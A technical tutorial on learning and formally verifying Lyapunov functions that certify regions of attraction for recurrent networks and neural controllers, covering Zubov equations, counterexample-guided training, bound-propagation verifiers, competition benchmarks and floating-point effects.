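V(x) = α(x) + α(F(x)) + α(F(F(x))) + …, with α(x) = |x − p|².

Suppose the linearization at p is stable. If x is in the region of attraction, the deviations eventually shrink geometrically and the total is finite. If x is outside it, the trajectory never comes within some fixed distance of p, because all states that close to p converge to p. Each step then adds at least a fixed amount, so the total is infinite.

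Removing the first term of the sum gives V(x) = α(x) + V(F(x)). Since a network can't output infinity, we rescale the total to W = 1 − exp(−V), with W = 1 where V is infinite. The equation becomes

1 − W(x) = exp(−α(x)) · (1 − W(F(x))).

This is the Zubov equation for a recurrent map. To see that it determines the region, let w be any bounded solution that is continuous at p with w(p) = 0, and apply the equation k times:

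1 − w(x) = exp(−[α(x) + … + α(Fᵏ⁻¹(x))]) · (1 − w(Fᵏ(x))).

For x in the region, the last factor approaches 1 as k grows, so 1 − w(x) = exp(−V(x)), which is positive. For x outside the region, the exponential goes to zero while the last factor stays bounded, so w(x) = 1. The solution is therefore unique, and the states with w(x) < 1 are exactly the region of attraction.

In continuous time, an integral replaces the sum, and the equation becomes ∇W·f = −ω(1 − W) for a positive definite function ω. *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2023) solves it for dx/dt = −x + x³, the example from the section on SOS. With ω = 2x², the solution is W = x², which equals 1 at x = −1 and x = 1, the ends of the true region of attraction.

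Serry and colleagues also multiply α by a weight that grows to infinity at the edge of a forbidden set. The total is then finite only for trajectories that converge without entering that set. In one of their examples, a discretized oscillator has to avoid a disc of radius 1/4. *Learning Neural Maximal Lyapunov Functions on SO(n)* (2026) applies the equation to systems whose state includes a rotation.

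### Learning the solution

To train a network w on the Zubov equation, we sample states and penalize the squared difference between the two sides of the equation. For a map, this requires only evaluating w and F, while the continuous-time version also needs the gradient of w.

A small residual does not show that w is useful, because the constant function w = 1 satisfies the equation everywhere. Only the condition w(p) = 0 rules out that function, but a network can meet the condition with a narrow dip at p. For the two-neuron network, suppose w is 1 outside a disc of radius 0.001 around p and drops to 0 inside it. The residual is then nonzero only at states that the next step takes into the disc, and these states make up about 0.014% of the square [−1, 1]². The mean squared residual is therefore below 0.00015, even though w is useless for estimating the region of attraction.

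Serry and colleagues add a second term that compares w with simulated values of W at some of the samples. They run each trajectory for a fixed number of steps, add up the weighted deviations, and set the label to 1 if the trajectory enters the forbidden set or diverges. Trajectories of a tanh network never diverge, so it needs a different rule. We can set the label to 1 when the running total passes a chosen limit, which eventually happens for every trajectory that settles at another attractor.

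Liu and colleagues prove that the error in w is small if the residual is small at every state and the boundary values are accurate. Checking a sample of states does not prove that these conditions hold. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (2026) studies error bounds that can be verified. *Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness* (2025) instead trains the dynamics themselves to satisfy the equation, but this changes the network whose region of attraction we want to know.

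### Why a sampled loss of zero is no proof

Suppose V is the squared distance from p in the two-neuron network, and the region to be certified is the disc of radius 1.36 around p. This disc extends slightly beyond the separatrix, and the states on the far side lead to the opposite decision. They make up about 0.017% of the disc, so there is about an 84% chance that 1,000 random samples will miss them all. More samples would solve the problem here, but not in higher dimensions. In a ten-neuron network, a ball of radius 0.1 fills only about 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ of the cube [−1, 1]¹⁰.

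Counterexample-guided training replaces random sampling with a search for violations:

1. Train V on the current set of states.
2. Search the chosen region for a state where V does not decrease.
3. If the search finds one, add it to the training set and return to step 1.
4. If it finds none, pass V to a verification program, unless the search was itself exhaustive.

A common way to search for violations is to start from random states and follow the gradient of V(F(x)) − V(x) uphill. This is fast but can miss some. Wang and colleagues instead use mixed-integer linear programming, a form of optimization in which some variables must be whole numbers. When V and F are both ReLU networks, this method finds the worst violation in a bounded region or proves that there is none. They then use the gradient of this worst violation to update the weights, instead of adding the state to a data set. For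 other systems, they first fit a ReLU network to the dynamics, and the proof applies to that network.

The training loop may never finish, because removing one violation can create another. Even when it stops, the result can be wrong if the last search missed a violation.

### Certified training

In certified training, the loss contains guaranteed bounds on V's change over boxes of states. For each box B, bound propagation passes the limits of the box through F and V to compute an upper bound U(B) on V(F(x)) − V(x) for all x in B. The loss penalizes every box whose U(B) is not negative. If the boxes cover a set and U(B) is negative on all of them, the decrease condition holds throughout the set, provided the bounds account for rounding.

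Bounds over large boxes are loose. In the two-neuron network, with squared distance as V, consider a square box centred on (0.5, −0.5). If its sides have length 0.1, V is at least 0.332 in the box and at most 0.117 after one step, so U(B) is about −0.215 and the box passes. With sides of 0.4, the two bounds are 0.133 and 0.354, so U(B) is positive and the box fails, even though V decreases at every state in it. One can split the box, or let training change V until the bounds are tight enough. Splitting produces more boxes, and their number grows exponentially with the dimension. A box that contains p can never pass, because V doesn't change at p.

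Shi, Hsieh and Zhang developed a method of this type in 2024. Li, Zhong and colleagues used it as a baseline in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025), where it succeeded in one of five runs on a four-state cart-pole (a pole balanced on a moving cart).

### Zubov functions for fixed systems

Liu and colleagues kept the system fixed and trained only W. Most of their networks had two hidden layers of 30 tanh neurons. They trained each one for 20 passes through 300,000 sampled states on a laptop without a graphics processor. For verification, they used dReal, an SMT solver, which is a program that proves a logical formula over real numbers or looks for a counterexample.

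The time-reversed Van der Pol oscillator has two state variables and an attractor at the origin. Its parameter μ controls how abruptly the motion changes. At μ = 1, the neural function certified 95.64% of the true region of attraction, and a sixth-degree SOS polynomial certified 94.17%. At μ = 3, the figures were 85.12% and 70.88%. The small gain at μ = 1 hardly justifies the effort of training a neural function, but at μ = 3 the neural function leaves about half as much of the region uncertified as the polynomial does.

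Verification took 973 seconds for μ = 1 and 442 seconds for μ = 3, roughly one to two times as long as training. The number of states is a poor predictor of verification time, since a two-state model of an electric power system took 3,375 seconds and a ten-state system only 356. A 20-state network of coupled oscillators needed 7.6 hours of training and 12.9 hours of verification.

In theory, the sublevel set at level 1 is the whole region of attraction. The highest levels that Liu and colleagues could verify for the oscillator were 0.898 and 0.640. They attribute such gaps to approximation error and to a compromise on network size, since a larger network would fit W better but take longer to verify.

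### The two-stage method

Li and colleagues train a controller and a Lyapunov function V together for continuous-time systems. In the first stage, they use the Zubov equation both to define the loss and to choose the training states. They estimate the region of attraction as the current sublevel set of V at a level just below 1. A gradient search collects one batch of states from inside this set and another from where V is close to 1. Random sampling would rarely find states inside the set, since even the final region for the cart-pole fills less than 1% of the training box.

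The algorithm also periodically enlarges the training box. It simulates trajectories from the current estimate and extends the box to include the farthest states that convergent trajectories reach. For a double integrator, a mass pushed by a limited force, the box grew from ±1 in both coordinates to ±27.6 in one and ±9.6 in the other.

Li and colleagues simulate only a short stretch of each trajectory, because simulating until convergence would be slow, and use the network's own value at the end of that stretch to estimate the rest of the total. The second stage is counterexample-guided training, with an extra penalty that keeps the sublevel sets from changing much.

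The table gives the average volumes of the regions and example verification times for the systems on which proofs were obtained. α,β-CROWN, a program based on bound propagation, was extended to handle the gradient of V.

| System | States | Two-stage region | Best earlier region | α,β-CROWN | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol | 2 | 57.6 | 20.2 | 3.9 s | 39,265 s |
| Double integrator | 2 | 302.5 | 130.3 | 3.0 s | 359 s |
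| Pendulum, high torque | 2 | 2,946.5 | 487.5 | 3.6 s | 1,480 s |
| Pendulum, low torque | 2 | 1,169.2 | 306.3 | 3.9 s | 1,709 s |
| Path tracking, high limit | 2 | 122.0 | 24.1 | 3.8 s | 114 s |
| Path tracking, low limit | 2 | 73.8 | 14.9 | 3.7 s | 142 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 306.1 | 0.93 | 76,443 s | no result |

According to the abstract, the smallest gain in volume is a factor of 5, but the gain for the double integrator is only 2.3. The earlier methods also work on discretized versions of the systems. The proofs show that trajectories enter and stay in a small sublevel set around the attractor. In the reported examples, this set takes up at most 0.08% of the region. Proving that trajectories converge to the attractor from there would require a local certificate.

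The largest gains, up to a factor of about 150,000, are for systems with six states, but the regions found for these systems are not certified. A gradient search found no violations, but α,β-CROWN could not prove the decrease condition. For one of these systems, a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, α,β-CROWN proved in 58 hours that trajectories never leave a particular sublevel set. For a quadrotor with twelve states, more than a million simulated trajectories all converged, but longer searches still often found violations.

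Li and colleagues also tested the stages separately on the cart-pole and the six-state quadrotor. After the first stage alone, every run passed the simulation test but failed the gradient search. Counterexample-guided training without the first stage failed both tests every time, as did the full method with random sampling.

### What carries over to a fixed network

Richards et al., Liu et al. and Serry et al. hold the dynamics fixed, so their methods apply directly to auditing a trained recurrent network. Wang et al. and Li et al. also train a controller, so when the decrease condition fails somewhere, training can change the system until the condition holds. This also changes the true region of attraction, so the volumes in the table reflect better controllers as well as better certificates. An auditor can't change a recurrent network's weights in this way, because the proof would then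 apply to a different network.

The parts of the two-stage method that train V still work without the controller. Sampling from both sides of the current boundary should help with any network that has more than a few neurons. Growing the box matters less for a plain tanh network, because every trajectory enters the cube [−1, 1]ⁿ after one step.

### Signs of failure

The loss falls as a sublevel set shrinks, so a collapsing set can look like success. The volume of the set and the values of V at states known to converge reveal the collapse. Li and colleagues warn that training only on states outside the current estimate causes collapse, while training only on states inside does not push the estimate to expand. The set can also collapse when training with the Zubov residual, as the narrow dip showed. The remedy is to include more labelled states from inside the region or give their labels more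 weight.

Two other problems follow from the Zubov equation itself. Rearranging it gives the amount by which the exact solution falls in one step:

W(x) − W(F(x)) = (exp(α(x)) − 1)(1 − W(x)).

The first factor goes to zero at the attractor and the second at the boundary of the region, so the decrease is small near both. An approximation that is off by up to ε can reduce the decrease by as much as 2ε, so violations tend to appear in these two places.

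Near the boundary, V becomes flat. In the two-neuron network, W is 0.971 at (0.1, −0.1) and 0.99991 at (0.01, −0.01). With ε = 0.01, we can guarantee decrease on the line between p and the origin only as far as about (0.05, −0.05). A smaller multiple of α makes W less flat there, but if the multiple is too small, W becomes infinitely steep at the boundary and just as hard to fit. Serry and colleagues scale α so that the largest total among the convergent samples is 40. In single-precision arithmetic, every label with a total above about 17 then rounds to exactly 1, the label for states outside the region.

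At the attractor, the same error of 0.01 leaves a disc of radius 0.14 in which decrease is not guaranteed. Violations clustered there are normal for a network without a built-in zero, and a quadratic certificate usually covers them. For the two-neuron network, the discs of radius up to 1.328 are large enough. If the violations extend beyond the quadratic region, V needs more training near p.

They can also mean that p is not a fixed point. Li and colleagues checked the published controllers from an earlier method and found that none of them held the system at its supposed resting state. For the double integrator, the controller applied a force of 0.3733 at the origin, where it should have applied none. Further training of V cannot fix this, so F(p) is worth evaluating before training starts.

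## Proving that a learned Lyapunov function is valid

Training ends with a function V that decreases at every state checked for violations. A proof must also cover the states that weren't checked. The programs that can produce such a proof work mostly on boxes, so we first have to state the Lyapunov theorem as a condition on a box.

### The condition on a box

Let B be a box around the attractor p, ρ a level of V, and κ a number between 0 and 1. Yang and colleagues require every state x in B to satisfy

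V(x) ≥ ρ, or both V(F(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and F(x) ∈ B.

If V is also continuous, zero at p and positive elsewhere in B, then every state in the set S = {x ∈ B : V(x) < ρ} converges to p.

The clause V(x) ≥ ρ exempts states outside S, so V may rise there and F may leave the box. A proof may be possible only with this exemption. When Yang and colleagues required V to decrease on the whole box for a six-state quadrotor, a gradient search kept finding violations during training. With the exemption, they obtained a controller they could verify.

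The clause with κ makes V fall by at least a fraction κ per step, so after k steps V is at most (1 − κ)ᵏ times its starting value. The clause F(x) ∈ B keeps the next state in the box B, where the condition holds. For n neurons, this second clause consists of 2n inequalities, one for each side of the box.

For the two-neuron network, squared distance to p decreases in the first section's box, with x₁ between 0.5 and 1.5 and x₂ between −1.5 and 0.6, but the corner (0.5, 0.6) leads to the wrong attractor. The box condition excludes that corner by limiting ρ. F takes a state out of the box exactly when 1.2x₁ − 0.8x₂ < 0.549, because the next x₁ is then below 0.5. The nearest such state to p is about (0.5, 0.063), where V ≈ 1.251, so the condition holds with ρ = 1.25 and a small enough κ. S is the part of the box within 1.118 of p, and its area is about 2.5 times that of the largest disc that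 fits inside the box.

Lowering ρ exempts more states from the condition, so if the condition holds at one level, it also holds at every lower level. Yang and colleagues can therefore find the highest level at which it holds by bisection, running the verification program once per trial level.

The program searches for a violation, meaning a state x in B with V(x) < ρ for which either V(F(x)) > (1 − κ)V(x) or F(x) lies outside B. If it proves that no such state exists, the condition holds.

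### The condition in continuous time

The tutorial by Li and colleagues gives a version for differential equations dx/dt = f(x), with two levels c₁ < c₂. Every state in B must satisfy

∇V(x)·f(x) ≤ −κV(x), or V(x) < c₁, or V(x) > c₂,

and every state on a face of B must satisfy

f(x)·n(x) ≤ 0, or V(x) > c₂,

where n(x) points straight out of the box. On the face where xᵢ has its upper limit, this means fᵢ(x) ≤ 0, and on the opposite face it means fᵢ(x) ≥ 0. The motion on the faces then never points outwards, so a trajectory that starts in the box with V ≤ c₂ can't leave through a face. Each face is itself a box with one dimension fewer, so the same programs can check it.

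A recurrent map can jump across a face, which is why the discrete condition checks F(x) ∈ B at every state of S instead.

The two conditions imply that every trajectory starting in B with V ≤ c₂ reaches the set where V ≤ c₁ within time ln(c₂/c₁)/κ and stays there. Convergence to p from that smaller set needs a separate proof.

### Checking a box by hand

On the line x₂ = −x₁, the two-neuron network reduces to the map s → tanh(2s), and we can use V(s) = (s − 0.9575)². Let B be the interval [0.1, 1]. One step maps B into [0.197, 0.965], which is inside B, so we only have to prove that V decreases.

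The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which computes a range for each quantity separately. For s in [0.1, 0.5], the next state is between 0.197 and 0.762, so the next V is at most 0.578. The current V is at least 0.209, its value at s = 0.5. Since 0.578 is larger than 0.209, these bounds do not prove that V decreases, although it does at every state in the interval. The method fails here because it compares the next V for s = 0.1 with the current V for s = 0.5.

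Splitting the interval reduces this error. The right half, [0.3, 0.5], passes, but [0.1, 0.3] does not. When we split [0.1, 0.3], [0.2, 0.3] passes and [0.1, 0.2] fails narrowly. Splitting [0.1, 0.2] gives two halves that both pass. On [0.1, 0.15], for example, the current V is at least 0.652 and V at the next step is at most 0.578. We have bounded seven intervals, and the four that passed cover [0.1, 0.5].

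For an interval [a, b] below p, the next V is largest at a and the current V is smallest at b. The interval therefore passes exactly when b < tanh(2a), which means that one step from a lands closer to p than b is.

### Why the attractor needs separate treatment

By this rule, if the first interval starts at 0.1, its right end must be below tanh(0.2) ≈ 0.197. The next five intervals must end below 0.375, 0.636, 0.854, 0.936 and 0.954. These limits are successive points on the trajectory that starts at 0.1, which approaches p without reaching it. So no finite number of intervals below p can reach it, and any interval that contains p fails the rule.

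Sharper bounds don't remove the difficulty, because V does not change at p. At a small distance e from p, V falls by about 0.97e². When e = 0.001, that is only about a millionth, and the error in the bounds has to be smaller.

The remedy is to exclude a small neighbourhood of p and cover it with a quadratic certificate from the linearization. On the line, the slope of tanh(2s) is at most 0.21 between 0.9 and 1, so each step there shrinks the distance to p by a factor of more than four. The four intervals above, together with [0.5, 0.75] and [0.75, 0.9], cover the remaining range, [0.1, 0.9]. The six intervals and the slope bound therefore prove that every s in [0.1, 1] converges to p.

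We choose a level c₁ so that all states of B with V ≤ c₁ lie in the region that the quadratic function certifies. We must prove this containment, which is another inequality on a box, and then we need to check the box condition only where V > c₁. A trajectory from S reaches the quadratic region after at most ln(ρ/c₁)/|ln(1 − κ)| steps, rounded up, which is 88 steps for κ = 0.1 and c₁ = ρ/10,000. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) takes this approach in continuous time, using a perturbation bound near the attractor and a solver for the outer shell and the faces of the box.

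A coding mistake can make the exclusion much larger than intended. Yang and colleagues found one in the code of a 2023 method by Wu, Clark and colleagues, for a six-state aircraft model. The code should have excluded only states whose coordinates were all below 0.1 in absolute value, but it excluded states where any coordinate was. In a box from −1 to 1 in each coordinate, the intended exclusion covers a millionth of the volume, while the actual one covers 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. After the error was corrected, the 2023 method could not finish training on this system.

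### SMT solving and the meaning of delta

The SMT solver dReal, which Gao, Kong and Clarke presented in 2013, takes the violation as a formula that may contain functions such as tanh and sine. Much like the hand calculation, it bounds each expression over a box, discards the parts of the box that cannot contain a solution, and splits the rest.

The user chooses a tolerance δ > 0, and dReal returns one of two answers. "Unsat" means that the formula has no solution, which proves the condition exactly, whatever δ is. "Delta-sat" means that the formula has a solution if each inequality is allowed to fail by up to δ. That solution may be a real violation of the condition or a false alarm, and evaluating V and F at that point often shows which.

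The tolerance therefore cannot cause a false condition to be proved, but it can prevent the proof of a true one. With δ = 0.001 in the example on the line, any state where V falls by less than 0.001 satisfies the weakened formula. This includes every state within about 0.032 of p, so the excluded neighbourhood must be at least that large to rule out false alarms. A smaller δ allows a smaller neighbourhood, but the check usually takes longer.

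Researchers still use SMT solvers for small systems. In 2025, for example, Bechihi and Kapnopoulos used one to verify a Lyapunov function with a quadratic part and a neural part. The main weakness of these solvers is speed, since a general-purpose solver makes little use of a network's layered structure.

### Mixed-integer programming for ReLU networks

If F and V are both built from ReLU neurons, we can describe the condition exactly with linear inequalities and variables that are 0 or 1. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation v lies between l < 0 and u > 0. Its output y = max(0, v) satisfies

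y ≥ 0, y ≥ v, y ≤ uz, y ≤ v − l(1 − z), with z equal to 0 or 1.

These inequalities force y = v when z = 1 and y = 0 when z = 0. The solver then maximizes V(F(x)) − (1 − κ)V(x) over the states in B with V(x) ≤ ρ. If the maximum is not positive, the decrease clause holds. Solving a similar problem for each side of the box determines whether F(x) stays in B.

To avoid trying every combination of zeros and ones, the solver first lets each z take any value from 0 to 1. This gives a linear program whose maximum is an upper bound on the true one. If the bound is too high, the solver splits the problem into two cases, one with a chosen z fixed at 0 and the other with it fixed at 1. The number of cases can double with each neuron. In Yang and colleagues' pendulum example, V has 40 neurons and the controller has 32. The condition uses V twice, at x and at F(x), so there are 112 neurons in total and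 up to 2¹¹², or about 5 × 10³³, combinations, though a solver can usually rule out most of them in groups.

The method does not apply directly to tanh networks or to physical systems whose equations contain sines or products. One has to replace these functions with piecewise linear approximations, and the proof holds for the original system only if it accounts for the approximation error.

### Passing linear bounds backwards

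The program α,β-CROWN bounds an expression by linear functions of the state x, so it takes into account that different quantities depend on the same x. For a ReLU neuron whose input v lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, the lower bound is αv, for any α from 0 to 1, and the upper bound is u(v − l)/(u − l). If the range of v doesn't contain zero, ReLU is linear there and needs no approximation. Tanh bends downwards for positive inputs, so a chord bounds it from below and a tangent from above.

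To see how the bounds pass backwards, consider proving that

G(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 0.5) + 0.8

is positive for x between −1 and 1. Its true minimum is 0.3. Interval arithmetic gives only G ≥ 0 − 1.5 + 0.8 = −0.7.

We start at the output and replace each neuron with a line. ReLU(x) has a positive coefficient, so a lower bound on G needs its lower line, αx. ReLU(x + 0.5) has a negative coefficient, so it needs its upper line. Its pre-activation ranges from −0.5 to 1.5, which makes that line 0.75(x + 1). Together they give

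G(x) ≥ (α − 0.75)x + 0.05.

With α = 0.75, the bound is 0.05 everywhere, which completes the proof. With α = 0, the bound drops to −0.7 at x = 1, no better than interval arithmetic. The verifier therefore adjusts α by gradient ascent.

In a deeper network, the pre-activations are linear combinations of earlier neurons. We substitute these combinations, collect the coefficients, choose a line for each earlier neuron according to the sign of its coefficient, and continue until only x remains. The final linear function reaches its minimum over a box at a corner, which we can find from the signs of its coefficients. According to Li and colleagues, a pass takes about as long as computing a gradient. Each pass requires a range for every pre-activation, which the verifier can find by treating each neuron in turn as the output.

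Linear bounds also settle the interval [0.1, 0.5] from the hand calculation without any splitting, if we write the decrease in V as the product

(tanh(2s) − s)(1.915 − s − tanh(2s)).

The chord of tanh(2s) gives a lower bound of 0.097 for the first factor, and its tangent at s = 0.3 gives 0.59 for the second. Both are positive, so V decreases throughout the interval. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) instead gets tighter bounds from a Taylor expansion with a bound on the second derivative. Expanding the decrease in V around s = 0.3 shows that the decrease is at least 0.07 on the same interval.

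### Branch and bound

When the linear bounds on a box are too loose, the verifier splits the box and bounds each part. For G, splitting at x = 0 gives the exact minimum of 0.3 on both halves. α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. One rule splits the longest edge. Another, which Li and colleagues often prefer, splits the coordinate where the edge length times the coefficient in the linear bound is largest.

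A small box passes the box condition if the same clause holds at every state in it. Boxes that cross the level V = ρ can't pass on the exemption alone, so the verifier has to prove the decrease slightly beyond S. If ρ is close to the highest valid level, the decrease may fail just outside S, and the boxes there have to be very small.

α,β-CROWN usually runs a gradient search for a violation before it computes any bounds. It then tries a single pass of linear bounds and starts splitting only if that fails. Enough splitting will prove the inequalities if they hold with a fixed margin outside the excluded neighbourhood, but without such a margin the process may never end.

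The verifier can also split on a neuron, treating v ≥ 0 and v ≤ 0 as separate cases in which ReLU is linear. *Closing the Loop* (2026) points out that splitting alone may not tighten the bounds, because ordinary bound propagation doesn't use the constraint on v when it bounds the other neurons. The β part of α,β-CROWN does use it. In the case v ≥ 0, G is at least G − βv for every β ≥ 0, so a lower bound on G − βv over the whole box is also valid for G in that case. The verifier adjusts β together with α to get the best bound.

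A more recent addition, Clip-and-Verify, uses bounds that fail on the whole region to shrink the part left to check. With α = 0, the lower bound on G is −0.75x + 0.05, which is negative at x = 1 but proves that G is positive for x < 0.067. Only [0.067, 1] remains to be checked. Both neurons are linear on that interval, so the next pass gives the exact minimum.

### The experiments of 2019 and 2024

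In *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019), Chang, Roohi and Gao trained a controller and a Lyapunov function together, using an SMT solver both to find counterexamples and to verify the result. According to Yang and colleagues, the method required the Lyapunov function to decrease over a whole region, handled only simple controllers and had trouble with systems of more than two dimensions. It worked on states within a distance of 6 from the attractor for the pendulum, and within 1.5 for a vehicle following a path.

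In 2024, Yang and colleagues replaced the solver in the training loop with a gradient search and ran α,β-CROWN only after training. They also verified systems in which the controller receives only part of the state and a second network, the observer, estimates the rest. The estimation errors then count as additional states. All the networks use leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs.

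| System | States | Neurons per layer in V | Neurons per layer in controller | Neurons per layer in observer | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 16, 16, 8 | 8, 8, 8, 8 | none | 33 s |
| Path tracking | 2 | 16, 16, 8 | 8, 8, 8, 8 | none | 39 s |
| Pendulum, angle only | 4 | quadratic V | 8, 8, 8 | 8, 8 | 94 s |
| Quadrotor | 6 | quadratic V | 8, 8 | none | 1.1 h |
| Quadrotor with lidar | 8 | quadratic V | 8, 8 | 8, 8 | 8.9 h |

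The networks are tiny by machine learning standards, and V is quadratic for the larger systems. The time required rises steeply with the number of states, although the systems also differ in other ways.

Yang and colleagues also compared α,β-CROWN with mixed-integer programming on models trained with Wu and colleagues' method. For the pendulum, α,β-CROWN took 11.3 seconds, most of it startup time, and the mixed-integer solver took 7.8. α,β-CROWN was faster on the two larger systems, taking 129 seconds against 448 for a four-state cart-pole and 217 against 1,935 for the six-state aircraft. Both methods used the faulty region for the aircraft, so those times show their relative speed but don't certify the aircraft.

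### Performance in 2025 and 2026

In the 2025 tests of the two-stage method, α,β-CROWN was much faster than dReal on every two-state system, as the table in the previous section shows. But α,β-CROWN took 21 hours to verify the four-state cart-pole, far longer than Yang and colleagues needed for their eight-state quadrotor, so the number of states alone doesn't predict verification time. The shape of V also affects it. Li and colleagues report that a quadrotor model from certified training was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

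In their entry in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the developers of α,β-CROWN claim that Clip-and-Verify reduces the size of the problem and the total time by over 50% for neural Lyapunov functions. *Neural Network Verification on lsnc VNN-COMP*, a listing on the benchmark results site Wizwand, gives 84.3 seconds with clipping and 115.27 without, which is only 27% less time, even though the number of subproblems fell from 142 million to 5.3 million. The listing is second-hand and may use another version of the benchmark, so it is only a reason for caution about the 50% figure.

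The annual neural network verification competition has included a Lyapunov benchmark called LSNC-ReLU. Its proposers describe the 2026 version in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark uses a shallow ReLU network in place of the equations of motion for a quadrotor with six states. The complete model has 275 parameters. The 80 problems have a total time limit of 0.6 hours, or about 27 seconds each.

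Each problem covers a random ring of states, c₁ < V(x) < c₂. A proof for one ring does not certify a region of attraction, which would require proofs for rings that together cover every level from the edge of a local certificate up to ρ. Because the dynamics are learned, a proof applies to the network and not to the physical quadrotor. This is no drawback when auditing a trained recurrent network, since the network is the system being audited.

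Another benchmark, cersyve, has control tasks with two to six state variables and models of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. It requires proving, over a whole bounded state space, that a safety constraint holds and that a set is forward invariant. Such a proof can show that trajectories never become unsafe, but not that they converge.

α,β-CROWN won overall in both years. The overall ranking combines many kinds of problem, most of them unrelated to stability, so it is only indirect evidence about Lyapunov functions.

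### Timeouts and dimension

After a timeout, the region may be invalid, or it may be valid but the bounds are still too loose to prove it. Bisection on ρ counts a timeout as a failure, so the final level may be lower than necessary. If the remaining boxes cluster around the attractor, excluding a larger neighbourhood may solve the problem. If they cluster near V = ρ, lowering ρ may solve it.

The more serious limit is the number of boxes. Halving every edge of an n-dimensional box produces 2ⁿ smaller ones. Covering the cube [−1, 1]¹⁰ of a ten-neuron tanh network with boxes of side 0.05 takes 40¹⁰, or about 10¹⁶, boxes. Checking a million per second would take more than 300 years. Adaptive splitting avoids small boxes where large ones pass the check, and tighter bounds allow larger boxes, but neither removes the exponential growth in general. If the splitting is done on neurons instead, the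 number of cases doesn't depend on the number of state variables, but it can be up to 2ᴺ for N neurons whose sign can change.

Full verification of this kind is therefore unrealistic for a network with hundreds of recurrent neurons unless most boxes pass while still large. A quadratic certificate may be the only one available, though it covers a smaller region.

### Tolerances that weaken the theorem

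Adding a tolerance to the Lyapunov decrease condition weakens what it proves. The first Lyapunov example in Li and colleagues' tutorial requires V(F(x)) − V(x) < ε, where the small number ε accounts for the attractor. This condition alone does not prove convergence, because V could rise by slightly less than ε at every step.

The accompanying code sets κ = 0.1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, so it checks V(F(x)) < 0.9V(x) + 10⁻⁶. If trajectories also stay in the box, applying this inequality repeatedly shows that V eventually falls to about ε/κ = 10⁻⁵. When V is the squared distance from p, the state ends up within about 0.003 of p. A local certificate covering that neighbourhood then completes the proof of convergence.

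Tolerances can also make a correct proof appear wrong. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the stated constraints. Ladner and colleagues explain that one program could then prove a property while another refuted a relaxed version of it, and both would count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample must satisfy the input constraints exactly. If it satisfies the output constraints only to within 10⁻⁴, it earns points but doesn't count against a program that proved the property. On the line from the hand calculation, V falls by less than 10⁻⁴ at every state within 0.01 of p, so each of these states could pass as a violation under such a tolerance.

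### Rounding in the verifier and in the network

The theorem concerns real numbers, but the verifier and the network both round. If the verifier ignores its own rounding errors, it may compute a bound of 10⁻⁹ when the correct bound is zero or negative. Some programs prevent this by rounding every bound outwards. The 2026 PyRAT report, for example, says that the program remains sound under floating-point arithmetic on an ordinary processor. With other programs, the user can require the bound to exceed zero by more than the accumulated error.

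The result also depends on the program being free of mistakes. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and gives 10 for a correct one, and some of its benchmarks contain hidden counterexamples to expose faulty programs. The developer of SobolBox, a 2026 entrant, describes its positive answers as high-confidence but unsound, meaning they are not proofs. The developers of Vibecheck, which took second place, wrote it in two months with an AI coding tool. For a safety claim, the same certificate is worth checking with two programs that do not share code.

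Even a perfect verifier proves a result only about F as the user has described it, but the deployed network computes a slightly different map F̃. The last digits of its output can change with the processor or the order of additions. Ladner and colleagues fix the software version and platform for checking counterexamples, but note that this makes borderline results reproducible while leaving them dependent on the implementation.

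We can include the difference in the proof. Suppose F̃(x) is always within η of F(x), and V changes by at most L times the distance between two states. Then

V(F̃(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + Lη.

If F(x) also stays at least η inside the box, and Lη/κ is below ρ, the deployed network never leaves S, and V eventually falls to about Lη/κ. For the region with ρ = 1.25 in the two-neuron network, L is about 2.24 and κ can safely be set to 0.1. With η = 10⁻⁶, a realistic value for 32-bit arithmetic, the state ends up within about 0.005 of p. In a 16-bit format, η can be several thousandths, and with η = 0.004 the state ends up within about 0.3 of p.

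The quadratic certificate improves this considerably. Close to p, the exact map shrinks deviations to at most 0.17 of their size, so the deployed network settles within about η/0.83 of p, or 0.005 even for η = 0.004. Because a network in floating-point arithmetic has finitely many states, every run ends in a cycle, possibly of more than one state, and the proof guarantees only that this cycle lies within that distance of p.

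## Enlarging a certified region and measuring what it misses

A verified Lyapunov function gives a certified region S that is often much smaller than the region of attraction. Training another function to enlarge S requires another verification. Using the recurrent map F to enlarge S usually takes less computation, because any state outside S that F sends into S must also converge to the attractor.

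### Adding preimages

The preimage of S is the set of states that F sends into S. In the two-neuron network, the state (0.9, 0.6) is 1.559 from p, so it lies outside the certified disc of radius 1.328. One step takes it to (tanh(0.6), tanh(0)) = (0.537, 0), which is 1.046 from p and inside the disc. The state (0.9, 0.6) therefore converges to p.

Let Sₖ be the set of states that are in S after k steps. Since trajectories that enter S never leave, S₁ contains S, S₂ contains S₁, and so on. Each Sₖ is also forward invariant, because if the kth state of a trajectory is in S, so is the next one. If S contains a ball around p, the union of these sets is the whole region of attraction, since every trajectory that converges to p enters the ball after finitely many steps.

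We can measure this growth in the square from −1 to 1 in both coordinates. The true region, x₁ > x₂, takes up half of it, an area of 2. Since p is only 0.0425 from two of the sides, little more than a quarter of a disc around p lies in the square. For the discs of radius 0.717 and 1.328, these parts have areas of 0.47 and 1.50, or 23% and 75% of the true region. Numerical integration gives approximate figures for the preimages:

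| Steps added | Starting from radius 0.717 | Starting from radius 1.328 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | 75% |
| 1 | 55% | 95% |
| 2 | 76% | 98.8% |
| 3 | 87% | 99.5% |

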